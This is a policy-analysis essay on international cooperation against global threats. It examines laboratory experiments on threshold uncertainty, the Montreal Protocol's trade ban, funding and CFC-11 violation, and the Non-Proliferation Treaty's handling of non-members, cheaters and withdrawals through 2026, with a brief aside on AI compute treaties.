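Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation break down. In their theory, it breaks down when the range of possible thresholds exceeds X/(c − b) chips, where X is the loss from catastrophe, c the cost of an expensive chip and b the direct benefit of a chip to its buyer. With their numbers this is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They tested the prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of success. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed. The share of students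 who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 18% with the widest range.

A later experiment casts doubt on part of this. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran a very similar game with 580 students in Vienna. When members' contributions were added together, uncertainty made no significant difference, as groups had a 60% chance of success with a known threshold and 50% with a widely uncertain one. In a weakest-link version, where every member had to reach the threshold individually, uncertainty cut the success rate from 90% to 15%. Average contributions hardly changed, but a few people gave little or nothing, and the others could not make up for them.

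The weakest-link version more closely matches a single-actor threat, and it is also where talking helped most. Pledges and proposals raised the success rate from 30% to 90% when the threshold was known, but only from 2% to 15% when it was highly uncertain.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies for AI. A treaty can replace that unknown threshold with a known limit, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does with training compute. But they set their limit well below the suspected danger, so a state that exceeds it slightly does not expect to destroy itself. This safety margin weakens the argument that defection is suicidal. The treaty therefore needs another deterrent against small violations, such as inspections with penalties or trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

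### From students to states

Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments in several ways. States negotiate for years and can inspect and punish each other, which should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. But the experimenters told every player the true odds and gave them all the same payoffs, whereas governments would have to argue about both. The Magdeburg and Vienna experiments also produced different results from nearly the same game, which is another reason not to apply their percentages to treaties. The finding that a few low contributors can ruin a weakest-link effort is safer to apply, since it follows from the rule and does not depend on who is playing.

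A state also contains groups with different interests. Jessica Green, a political scientist interviewed in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, thinks the main obstacle to climate agreements is the fossil fuel industry's influence over governments, not the collective action problem that Barrett studies. If she is right, a state may break a treaty that benefits its people because the companies or officials who would gain from breaking it have more say in the decision.

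## How did the ozone treaty bring in almost every state, and what did cheating cost?

Every state joined the Montreal Protocol, even though the companies that made CFCs stood to lose a profitable product and any state could have left protecting the ozone layer to others. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, counts the protocol among the rare treaties with universal ratification. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

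Manufacturers liked CFCs for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the gases are stable and do not burn. That stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever it escapes, and it takes about half a century for most of it to break down.

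### The rules in the text

The Protocol limits how much of each gas a country produces and consumes, not how much it emits. Officials can count the tonnes that leave a factory or cross a border more easily than the gas that leaks from millions of old refrigerators. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. Each party reports these figures every year.

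In 1987 the industrialized parties promised only to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. They could tighten this limit quickly because the treaty separates amendments from adjustments. An amendment, which may add a new gas to the treaty, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on a gas the treaty already covers. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries. The adjustment binds every party about six months later, including any that voted against it. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned the promise to halve CFCs into a promise to phase them out completely by 1996.

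Developing countries that used little of the gases got ten more years to meet each limit. China and India wanted money as well as time, but the Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists nothing more generous for them than an article on "technical assistance". In 1990 the parties replaced that article with one that created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of complying. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

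An executive committee manages the Fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The amounts remain small for a global programme. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million that the Ozone Secretariat counts as left over from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which found the Chinese foam makers, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

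Parties that miss their targets under the treaty face mild consequences. A committee of ten parties hears each case, and a government can report itself. The committee usually recommends a timetable and some help, and in serious cases the parties can issue a warning or suspend a state's privileges under the treaty. In 1995 Russia and several other former Soviet states announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties let international funding go ahead on conditions that included limits on Russia's exports of the gases. Russia closed its last CFC factories at the end of 2000, after producing CFCs for about five years longer than the rules allowed.

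### How the trade ban works

The treaty treated states outside it much more harshly. Under the text in force, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports from non-parties of listed products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators. Parties must discourage the export of CFC technology to non-parties and may not subsidize it. The drafters also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but the parties later judged this impractical.

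Article 4 also exempts a non-party from the ban if the parties decide that it obeys the limits and has supplied the data to show this. A state that has joined the Protocol but rejected an amendment counts as a non-party for the gases that amendment covers, so joining the original treaty is not enough to avoid the ban on those gases.

Without the ban, CFC producers could have moved their factories to countries outside the treaty and sold their output back to the parties. But Scott Barrett, whose treaty game appeared in the previous section, thinks the ban's greater effect was to persuade states to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) write in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that it created a "tipping situation", in which joining becomes a state's better choice once enough others have joined.

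We can see how this could happen by adding trade to the earlier example of ten countries, where each cut cost 1 and gave every country 0.3. Suppose that trade in the goods concerned is worth 0.2 to each country for every country it trades with, and that the treaty bans this trade between parties and non-parties.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
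|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

If six other countries have joined, a country still does slightly better by staying out. If seven have, it does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each new member. Outsiders still free-ride, but they lose more trading partners as membership grows. Once all ten countries have joined, nobody loses any trade, and the total gain from the cuts is 20, compared with 8 under the earlier treaty of four countries.

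A country does better by joining once the number of other members exceeds (n − 1)/2 + (c − b)/2v, where n is the number of countries, c is the cost of cutting, b is the benefit to each country and v is the value of trade with one partner. In the example, this threshold is 6.25. If trade with each partner were worth only 0.05, the threshold would be 11.5, and the ban would fail because there are only nine other countries. A trade ban can bring in every country only if the trade is valuable enough.

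In the table, it is also stable for nobody to join. A small treaty with a trade ban mostly hurts its own members, so the ban needs many members, or important ones, behind it from the start. Drafters can delay a treaty's effect until enough states have ratified it. The United States, Japan and most of western Europe, which made most of the world's CFCs, joined the Montreal Protocol early, so an outsider without its own factories had few other places to buy them.

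Outsiders might retaliate with trade barriers of their own. The economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a "climate club" assumes that all countries would promise in advance not to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg criticize this assumption because a country has little reason to keep such a promise once others have put tariffs on its goods. They show that when retaliation is possible, linking trade to a public good can at best produce a game with two stable outcomes, as in the table, and at worst leaves a prisoner's dilemma.

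They then tested the idea on volunteers. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the public good for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Groups in the first version tried the link more often, but it succeeded less often. Players earned more overall in the second version, particularly when trade was worth little. The result is evidence for preferring a jointly negotiated ban like Montreal's to tariffs that one country imposes alone, although it comes from a laboratory game.

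Evidence from the real treaty is harder to get, because states joined for many reasons at about the same time. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. Barrett's account predicts this pattern. Under simple free riding, early ratifications would instead discourage later ones, because each new member makes it more comfortable to stay out.

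### Would states have joined anyway?

Some economists think the Protocol mostly recorded what rich states already wanted to do. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but even a tenth of the benefits would exceed the costs several times over. Cutting CFCs was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that other countries' early cuts were also consistent with voluntary action.

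Industry also had reasons to change sides. A few chemical companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. DuPont opposed regulation for years, then began supporting international limits in 1986. It knew how to make substitutes, but they cost more than CFCs, and few customers would have bought them without a ban. American companies also feared that the United States would regulate them but not their foreign competitors. A worldwide phase-out covered those competitors too and gave American companies a market for new products.

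These explanations account well for the countries that led the negotiations, but not for why every other state followed. A poor country near the equator had less to gain from preventing skin cancer, owned no patents on substitutes and expected its demand for refrigerators to grow. The extra ten years, the Fund and the trade ban all addressed these reasons for staying out. China and India joined soon after the Fund was set up, which suggests that money mattered, but the trade ban was also beginning to take effect by then. Nobody can say with much confidence how many states would have joined with only the Fund or only the ban.

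The treaty's later extension to HFCs offers a partial test. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat, and in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 the parties agreed to reduce HFCs as well. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in countries that joined various treaties with a weighted average of countries that did not. By this method, Kigali sharply reduced HFC emissions among its participants, while neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement had a detectable effect on greenhouse gas emissions. The paper attributes the difference to the treaties' design. A state that defects from Kigali can lose something valuable that the others keep, whereas the only punishment for defecting from Paris is that climate policy as a whole may fail, which hurts everyone.

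The finding fits Barrett's view in *The Paris Agreement* that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it coordinates what states do. He credits the protocol with cutting greenhouse gases by four to five times as much as Kyoto attempted, since CFCs also trap heat. But Kigali differs from Paris in more than its design. It covers a few industrial gases that have substitutes, while Paris covers nearly everything that burns fuel. Kigali's ban on trade with non-parties also doesn't start until 2033, so lost trade cannot have caused any reductions yet, although governments may have acted in anticipation. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Fund and the available substitutes probably explain much of this progress.

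### Thirteen thousand unexplained tonnes

The parties reported close to zero production of CFC-11 from 2006 on, four years before the 2010 deadline. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but with almost no new production, the amount in the air should have fallen steadily.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, measured in air samples from remote stations around the world, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. By their simplest calculation, extra emissions were 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Results from a more detailed model suggested that changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of this.

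Several clues pointed to illegal production. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, so the new source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial pollutants. Old equipment was also unlikely to have started leaking so much faster all at once. But measurements from the remote stations could not show which country was responsible, because the gas had mixed with the surrounding air before it reached them.

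Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced the source using stations much closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations take measurements often enough to record short spikes when the wind blows from a polluted area. The researchers ran weather models backwards from each spike to estimate where the gas had come from. They reported in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from anywhere without a station nearby, which in 2019 included most of the world.

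After the first reports, the Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers, and two further papers in *Nature* described the result in 2021. Montzka and his colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly the level of 2008–2012. Sunyoung Park and her colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their level in 2014–2017, to 5,000. Park's team also found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, had declined there a year or two earlier, as would be expected if factories had stopped making CFC-11 and builders had then used up the stock.

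The first published evidence of the extra emissions came about five years after they began, and the emissions fell a year later. National reports showed nothing wrong during that time. Governments can report only the production they know about and are willing to admit, and the Protocol has no inspectors to search for hidden factories. Scientists discovered the violation while measuring the atmosphere for research, helped by the fact that the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the globe.

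The damage was fairly small. In the late 1980s the world emitted roughly 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, so an extra 13,000 tonnes is under 4% of that. As the first section described, ten years of such production would delay the end of the ozone hole by only a few years, and the actual episode seems to have been shorter. Some of the damage is still to come. Montzka and his colleagues estimated that the illegal production had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, from which it will escape slowly. The upper figure equals about two years of peak emissions. They still expected the further ozone loss to be limited, provided that the production had stopped.

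### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Scientists assess the ozone layer for the parties every four years. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. More recent estimates are a little less optimistic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which covers a report by NOAA and NASA, says researchers expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s.

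The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about compliance. In 2025 the hole was among the smallest in decades, and WMO (2026) calculated that the amount of ozone missing at its worst point was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 it was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. The scientists quoted by The Pulse of NH think the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

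An exemption in the treaty may do more harm than the CFC-11 violation. The Protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the negotiators believed that only 0.5% of these feedstocks escaped and that their use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a *Nature Communications* study that found their use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

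The parties have done little to catch the next violation sooner. Measurements show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the air than national reports can explain, the same kind of discrepancy that exposed the CFC-11 production. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties encouraged each other to share HFC-23 data voluntarily and asked for more research. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, or on measures against illegal trade. The existing network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

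### What works only against a slow harm

Much of the patience shown by the Protocol's parties makes sense only because ozone damage builds up slowly. They could begin by promising to halve CFCs and tighten that promise later, because a few more years of production made the problem somewhat worse but not irreversible. For the same reason, they could give developing countries ten extra years and tolerate the five that Russia took without permission. They could hardly have responded to Russia with a timetable and a grant if there had been a real chance that any one of its factories would destroy the ozone layer in a single day.

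The long delay before anyone noticed the CFC-11 emissions was tolerable for the same reason. Most of the damage could still be avoided when the evidence arrived. If a virus had already escaped, detection would come too late, even if the measurements identified the laboratory perfectly. Atmospheric monitoring also works only when a violation leaves something in the air to measure, and many forbidden activities do not.

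The Fund and the adjustment procedure would still help if the harm were sudden rather than gradual. A state that lacks the money to comply needs help either way. The power to tighten limits within months, without waiting for every parliament to ratify them, would be more useful against a threat that changes quickly.

The trade ban would only partly work against a threat that a single actor could cause. In the calculation for the ten countries, the ban gives outsiders the same reason to join however fast the harm arrives, provided that they need what the members sell. But it took time to work. The last state ratified the Protocol in 2009, twenty-two years after its adoption. This delay did little damage because the late joiners used so little of the gases, but with a single-actor threat, any capable state is dangerous for as long as it waits for the tipping point before joining. The ban may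 also never put pressure on a state that can make everything it needs at home. And it punishes states only for staying outside the treaty or refusing its amendments, so it gave no protection against the foam makers, who were working inside a party that had accepted the limits on CFCs.

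## How has the Non-Proliferation Treaty coped with states that stay out, cheat or leave?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has had every gap described in the first section. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya joined but cheated, with help from suppliers whose governments failed to control them. North Korea joined, cheated, left and then tested a bomb. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and nearly all the others belong to the treaty.

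### What each side promised

Article IX of the treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then. *The Nuclear Club* calls these five the "legacy members" of a club that closed to new entrants on that day.

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. In Article II, every other party promises not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors use the state's accounts, along with cameras and seals, to confirm that nobody has diverted any to weapons.

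In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", a phrase in the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council but needs nobody's approval.

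Articles IV and X together let a party legally build much of what it needs for a weapon and then give notice of withdrawal, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

States without nuclear weapons had a reason to accept this unequal arrangement, because it also restrained their neighbours. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kaplow reports in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that most of the 62 that answered would give up this right only if their neighbours did too. These governments saw themselves in something like the assurance game described earlier.

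### Three states outside

India objected to a treaty that let China keep its nuclear weapons and forbade India to build any. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, was already working on its own bomb. Both countries tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

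Other states put much less pressure on these three than the ozone treaty put on its outsiders. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group to coordinate their export controls, and they later agreed not to supply states that refused full IAEA safeguards. In 2008 they exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with it. India gained access to civil nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. Kaplow cites several analysts who see the American deal with India as one sign that the regime is in decline.

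The treaty did better with states whose circumstances changed. South Africa dismantled the small arsenal it had secretly built and joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil ended their weapons efforts, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. France and China, whose weapons the treaty had recognised from the start, did not join until 1992. Fifty-one states joined during the 1990s, which in Kaplow's data was the only decade of the nuclear age when no state began a weapons programme.

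### Iraq, Libya and the limits of inspection

Besides the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, Kaplow counts sixteen states that have had an active nuclear weapons programme since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the NPT for at least part of that time. He counts a member as violating the treaty if it seeks nuclear weapons, whether or not the IAEA's governing board has formally found it in breach.

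Iraq, a party since 1969, showed how little the original inspections could find. Inspectors checked the material a state had declared, at the sites it had declared. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, some in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers there.

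In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors wider access to check that a state's declaration is complete, including at sites where the state says it keeps no nuclear material. They can also take environmental samples, such as dust, which can contain traces of uranium from enrichment. But the protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a government that plans to cheat can decline.

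Many parties had not even met the older requirements. The treaty gives a new member eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but Kaplow finds that only 55% of members had one in 1995. Saudi Arabia took twenty years, and the United States, its ally, tolerated the delay. States with very little nuclear material could also sign a protocol that exempted them from most inspections. Until 2005 the IAEA could not check whether these states qualified, although nobody has found a state using the exemption to hide a weapons programme.

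Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003, by Kaplow's dates, and belonged to the NPT for most of that time. It bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose suppliers worked in several countries that were parties to the treaty. American and British intelligence agencies, not IAEA inspectors, exposed the programme. They intercepted a shipment of parts in October 2003, and Libya renounced the programme that December. Some observers think Libya's leaders feared an invasion like the recent one in Iraq. The inspectors' failure did little harm because Libya was still far from a bomb after three decades.

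A false alarm can do great harm too. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspectors had returned to Iraq a few months earlier and reported no evidence of this, but the American government did not trust their findings.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, long after the deadline. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from this work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In May the Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North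 Korea suspended it.

The American government considered bombing the North Korean reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Instead, it negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

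North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA board reported the case to the Security Council in February, and the Council expressed concern in April but took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed broad sanctions.

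*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* defends the treaty's record on North Korea. It argues that the NPT and the IAEA were not designed to enforce compliance, so their task was to make the violation visible, and they did. This is fair to the inspectors, who found the discrepancy quickly and gave other governments fourteen years' warning before the first test. The Agreed Framework also made good use of some of that time. But early detection gave other governments only an opportunity to stop North Korea, and none of them found a way to do it whose consequences they were willing to accept.

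### Iran stays in, but inspectors lose sight of its uranium

Iran is still a party to the NPT and has long denied seeking a bomb. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had breached its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The IAEA cannot punish states itself, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to restrict its programme and accept extensive monitoring in exchange for an end to the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits.

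By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2015 deal had limited enrichment to 3.67%, and a bomb needs about 90%. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for roughly ten bombs.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and nobody has ever inspected the plant. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that its exact location and condition are unknown. The United States joined the twelve-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating.

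A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States was still fighting Iran in November. Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by Arab News, says nuclear facilities have been hit in this war too. Reuters, in Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Both reports could be true if the damage in 2026 was limited.

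Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The only place in Iran they have visited since February 2026 is the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to a statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to other uses. It does not know where the highly enriched uranium is. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran has stored some of it, but not what is inside the tunnels.

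Tehran blames the attacks, and argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA board, would learn whatever inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The four Western governments reply that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They have the stronger legal case, but Iran's fear is reasonable. Any treaty that relies on both inspections and force faces this problem, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to hide even material it is allowed to have. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also ended the regular checks that had let inspectors measure the stockpile.

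In June 2026 the IAEA board demanded urgent cooperation from Iran but did not refer it to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The board made the referral in September, for the first time in twenty years. The Council will probably struggle to agree on a response, because any of its five permanent members can veto one. Two of them, Russia and China, joined Iran in November in declaring that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had ended.

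Iranian politicians are also openly discussing withdrawal. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called on the government to consider it, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* ("The bills are ready"). Russia has said it does not want Iran to leave. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said members had already drafted withdrawal bills and would quickly pass one if the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. If Iran left, it would be the second state to do so, and the first to leave after other states had bombed its inspected facilities.

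### The failed conference of 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference in New York lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that an important reason was a sentence in the draft under which Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping the criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

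Negotiators had already weakened the text to try to reach agreement. They had removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty on their nuclear arsenals that expired in February 2026. The conference still failed, as the previous two had. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the last agreed document dates from 2010.

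Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". One reason for less alarm is that the treaty's obligations do not depend on these documents, which any single party can block. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that they should not focus on such issues. But the disagreement over Iran was about how to treat a suspected violation and an attack on inspected facilities. A regime whose members cannot agree on such matters is in trouble, even if they still support the treaty's general aims.

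### Did the treaty keep the number down?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The present total of nine looks good by comparison. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from a Washington research institute, adds that only one state has withdrawn and that none has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. (North Korea may be a partial exception, since American intelligence suspected that it had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs while it was still a party.)

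These facts do not show that the treaty caused the restraint. Iceland, for example, would not have built a bomb even without the NPT. If most of the states that joined never wanted nuclear weapons, the treaty would have an excellent record even if it had no effect. Political scientists say such a treaty screens its members rather than constraining them.

In a 2016 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from that of states' existing preferences. Because members and non-members wanted different things from the start, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how willing each state was to take on treaty commitments and allowed for this in the comparison. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The researchers suggest that cheating has worse consequences for members because the treaty reveals what states are doing, and that domestic politics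 also helps keep members to their promises.

Other researchers have reached different results. Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised thirteen quantitative studies whose findings varied, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that statistics cannot answer the question. This doubt is reasonable because nearly every state has joined, and the few that stayed out, such as India and Israel, had unusually strong reasons to want a bomb. Researchers therefore have few similar non-members to compare with members.

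Kaplow asks, more narrowly, whether members become more likely to violate the treaty when others do. He used data on every NPT member except the five nuclear-weapon states for each year from 1968 to 2010, about 5,000 observations in all. For each year he calculated how much the number of members seeking nuclear weapons had changed over the previous three years. He tested whether this change was associated with a state's own chance of having a weapons programme, allowing for its wealth, alliances, conflicts and nuclear rivals.

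An increase of one violator in the trend was associated with roughly double the odds that a member had a nuclear weapons programme. For most states, the chance was so small that it remained small even when doubled. For the few with a serious risk of seeking a bomb, a change from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance of having a programme.

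This association remained when Kaplow counted only violations outside a state's own region, so it probably does not just reflect states feeling threatened when a neighbour starts building a bomb. A worsening trend was also associated with a much larger increase in weapons programmes among members than among non-members. This suggests that members had been relying on the treaty and lost confidence in it. The trend mattered only when enough members accepted full inspections, presumably because a record without violations is not reassuring if nobody has looked for them.

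The evidence is limited because only nine members ever violated the treaty by Kaplow's definition. His trend also has the same value for every state in a given year, so it could partly reflect other changes in the same period, such as the end of the Cold War. If he is right, though, the harm from a violation includes the programmes that other states start because of it. This is a version of the Chayeses' worry that a regime could collapse after enough defections.

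The chapter *Enforcement* in Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), finds that a violator is less likely to face costly measures if it belongs to more of the regime's agreements. Other states seem to treat membership as a sign that they can win the violator back. That may often be sensible, but it also gives a state that plans to cheat a reason to join as many agreements as it can.

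### Why a new bomb did not end the regime

After North Korea built a bomb, its leaders still had to decide whether to use it, and they knew that the United States could destroy their country in return. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, has probably helped to keep North Korea from using its weapons in the twenty years since its first test. It also helped to limit the damage to the treaty, because American promises of protection meant that Japan and South Korea could stay in the NPT without bombs of their own.

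Scholars disagree about how safe this makes the spread of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz argued that new nuclear states would behave cautiously because the consequences of a war would be so obvious. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces have accidents, misread warnings and lose control of equipment, and that threats of retaliation do not prevent such mistakes. Sagan's objection is hard to dismiss, but even the danger he describes builds up over time.

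Suppose that a new nuclear state has a 0.2% chance each year of starting a nuclear war. The risk over twenty years is about 4%. If diplomats persuade it to disarm after five years, as South Africa did of its own accord, the total risk is only 1%. A late response to the violation therefore still removes most of the danger. (The percentages are only illustrative.)

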